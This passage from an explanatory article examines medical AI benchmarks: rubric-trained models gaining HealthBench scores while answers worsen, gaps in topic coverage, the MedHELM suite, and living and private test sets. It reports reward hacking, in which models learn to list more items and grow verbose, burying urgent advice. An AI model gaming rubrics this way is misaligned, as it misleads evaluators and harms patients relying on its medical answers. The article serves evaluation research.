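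With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, that figure stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still seemed to get worse. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly one for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness.

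Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics contain. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. In their training rubrics, 90% of the weight was for including something. HealthBench was better balanced, but 76% of its weight was still for inclusion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split with HealthBench itself after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria that several doctors had agreed on, such as stating clearly when someone needs emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which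 was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in text.

Shortening answers by 42% did not change the score on the doctors' agreed criteria. Changing how the points add up raised it to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score. The new method grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, so a minor tip could no longer make up for a missing warning.

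Before any training, the team also measured how edits to an answer changed the original reward. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on such a reward will therefore learn to name more items.

Some results point the other way. In the same experiments, training Qwen3-4B to imitate good example answers raised its HealthBench score by 9 points, more than rubric rewards did. Its score on the doctors' agreed criteria also rose, although it lost nearly 6 points on MedQA. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, which shows that it doesn't have to make models wordy. The team cautioned that shorter answers can still contain shortcuts.

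In both of the experiments that found harm, AI models judged the answers, and doctors might have disagreed with them. The two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also sometimes disagreed with each other. When judging without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's medical answers about two thirds of the time and the other nearly always. The trained models were also small. There is good evidence that training on a rubric can raise the score while making answers worse, at least as judged by other models.

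This is suspected, but not established, in the leading commercial systems. OpenAI designed HealthBench and had a large lead on its hardest part in February 2026. The company could have trained on similar rubrics, the people who decided what a good answer contains could also have guided how OpenAI's models reply, or the models could have been better. OpenAI now penalises longer answers when it reports HealthBench scores, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This suggests that the company saw length as a problem, but it doesn't show how the answers became long.

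### What the average hides

A single average also doesn't show what the test covers. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. On these conversations, the systems it examined scored between 3.4 points below and 4.7 points above their overall scores, so the average isn't badly misleading for mental health as a whole.

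The mix within those conversations is more worrying. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of them (about 89), suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders for 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis for 0.9% (about 3). If a model that usually scores 60% gets 0 on all three psychosis conversations, its HealthBench score will fall by less than 0.04 percentage points, too little to notice on the leaderboard. Reporting psychosis separately wouldn't help much, because three conversations are too few to give a reliable score, so the benchmark needs more of them.

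In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) found the same thing across six benchmarks, including HealthBench. They used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from these benchmarks. Only 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from a collection of forum posts. Chronic disease management accounted for 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States.

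The comparison with visits isn't quite fair, since people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't see a doctor for. The reported 4.6% for older adults is probably too low, because the team counted people as older adults only if the question gave some sign of their age. They also didn't test whether models do worse on the rare topics. Their proposal is modest and seems right. They want benchmark developers to publish a description of their questions, as clinical trial reports describe their patients.

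### Broad suites

Another response is to use many tests at once. MedHELM, which a Stanford-led team published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, combines 37 benchmarks. The team listed 121 tasks that health workers do, from planning treatment to scheduling staff, and had 29 clinicians check the list. It then found or made at least one benchmark for each of 22 groups of tasks. Twelve of the 13 new benchmarks use hospital records.

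The results would be hard to guess from MedQA scores. The nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored between 0.74 and 0.85 (out of 1) on writing clinical notes but only between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. A hospital that wants help with billing codes can check how the models scored on that task. A developer would also find it harder to raise 37 different scores with one trick than to raise a single score.

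MedHELM's main ranking loses some of this detail because it uses the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across the benchmarks. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so small differences in score can produce large differences in win rate. DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%, but their average scores were 0.75 and 0.68. Fifteen of the 22 groups contain only one benchmark, so a fault in that benchmark affects everything the suite reports about that group's tasks. Testing one model costs between $805 and $1,850, which a company can easily afford but a small hospital may not be able to.

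A jury of three AI models scores the answers on the 13 free-text benchmarks. The team compared the jury's scores with clinicians' scores on 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). A version of ROUGE had an agreement of 0.36 with the clinicians.

That last figure makes ROUGE look only somewhat worse than the jury. Word overlap was a rough guide to quality when the models' answers were meant to be helpful, but not in the Kenyan competition, where people had a reason to copy the question. The jury's 0.47 also comes from ordinary answers. It doesn't show how well the jury would grade answers from a model trained to score well with it, and GPT-4o-mini's record as a grader is not encouraging.

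Most suites also mark only the final answer. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that this isn't enough for systems that carry out several steps of clinical work. They want tests to cover the reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources. A system might, for example, reach the right diagnosis after ordering three scans that the patient didn't need.

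### Withheld and renewed tests

MedHELM's team keeps 14 of its datasets private, both to protect patients and to keep the questions out of training data. Researchers submit a model, and the team runs it and publishes the score. The private sets also help to check the public ones, because a model that does well only on the public tests may have seen their questions. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in the private questions, and doctors found plenty of mistakes in MedQA once they could read it. Hiding questions also doesn't stop developers from training models on the test task.

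A designer can instead replace the questions regularly. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that writes new questions from patient records. A language model collects facts from a patient's old notes. It then reads the note a doctor wrote when admitting the patient and writes questions the doctor might have asked, with answers drawn only from the older facts.

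Doctors reviewed the initial 675 questions, with two doctors assigned to each, and judged 83.7% clinically relevant. Removing the poor ones left 508. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of answers from different systems, very few statements were false, so the main fault was omission.

The doctors had to approve the program only once. The team then ran it on admissions from 2026 and got 1,000 new questions without further review. One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, found 70% of the facts in the new set and 73% in the old one, so the new questions were about as hard. The three-point difference is small enough to use the new set to detect contamination, which can raise scores by much more, but too large to compare this year's best model with last year's. If the new questions are like the first batch, about 160 of the 1,000 aren't clinically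 relevant.

This is probably the best available defence against leaked questions, but it requires access to hospital records, which few groups have, and so far it covers only Stanford's hospitals. It also doesn't settle what counts as a good answer. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of their questions and found that 87 had at least one other reasonable interpretation, with a different answer. When they scored each reply against the answer it matched best, the share of facts found rose by 12 points. Allowing more answers will always raise scores somewhat, but a developer who trains a model on a single set of official answers may be teaching it one doctor's habits.

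### Checklists for designers

Checklists require far fewer resources than any of this. MedCheck is a list of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks, covering five stages from design to governance. Wenxuan Wang and colleagues wrote it for *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the survey that found little protection against contamination. They also found that benchmark designers rarely test whether a model's answers stay the same under small changes or whether it knows when it is unsure.

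The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues ends with eight recommendations for designers, including defining what they are measuring, checking that skills such as following a strict answer format don't affect the score, and choosing questions that represent the whole task. Exams that forbid calculators, for example, use convenient numbers, so a model that passes one may still fail at ordinary arithmetic. Only 16% of the papers reviewed used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

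A checklist like this can prevent careless mistakes and help buyers see what a benchmark lacks. But deciding whether a benchmark meets each item is partly a matter of opinion. When two of the reviewers read the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Designers who assess their own work will presumably be more generous than outside reviewers.

The greater limitation is that a checklist describes a benchmark on the day of its release. HealthBench would do well on many of the items, since doctors wrote the criteria and OpenAI compared the grader's decisions with doctors' decisions. In the rubric experiments, the trouble began later, when a model trained against criteria of this kind. To catch that, doctors would have to compare answers from the current top-ranked systems with those from older systems, without seeing the rubric. MedHELM's team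 recruited 20 clinicians to rate 56 answers, so a yearly check of that size is affordable. It would be too small to rank the leading systems, but it could show whether doctors still prefer the highest-scoring answers.
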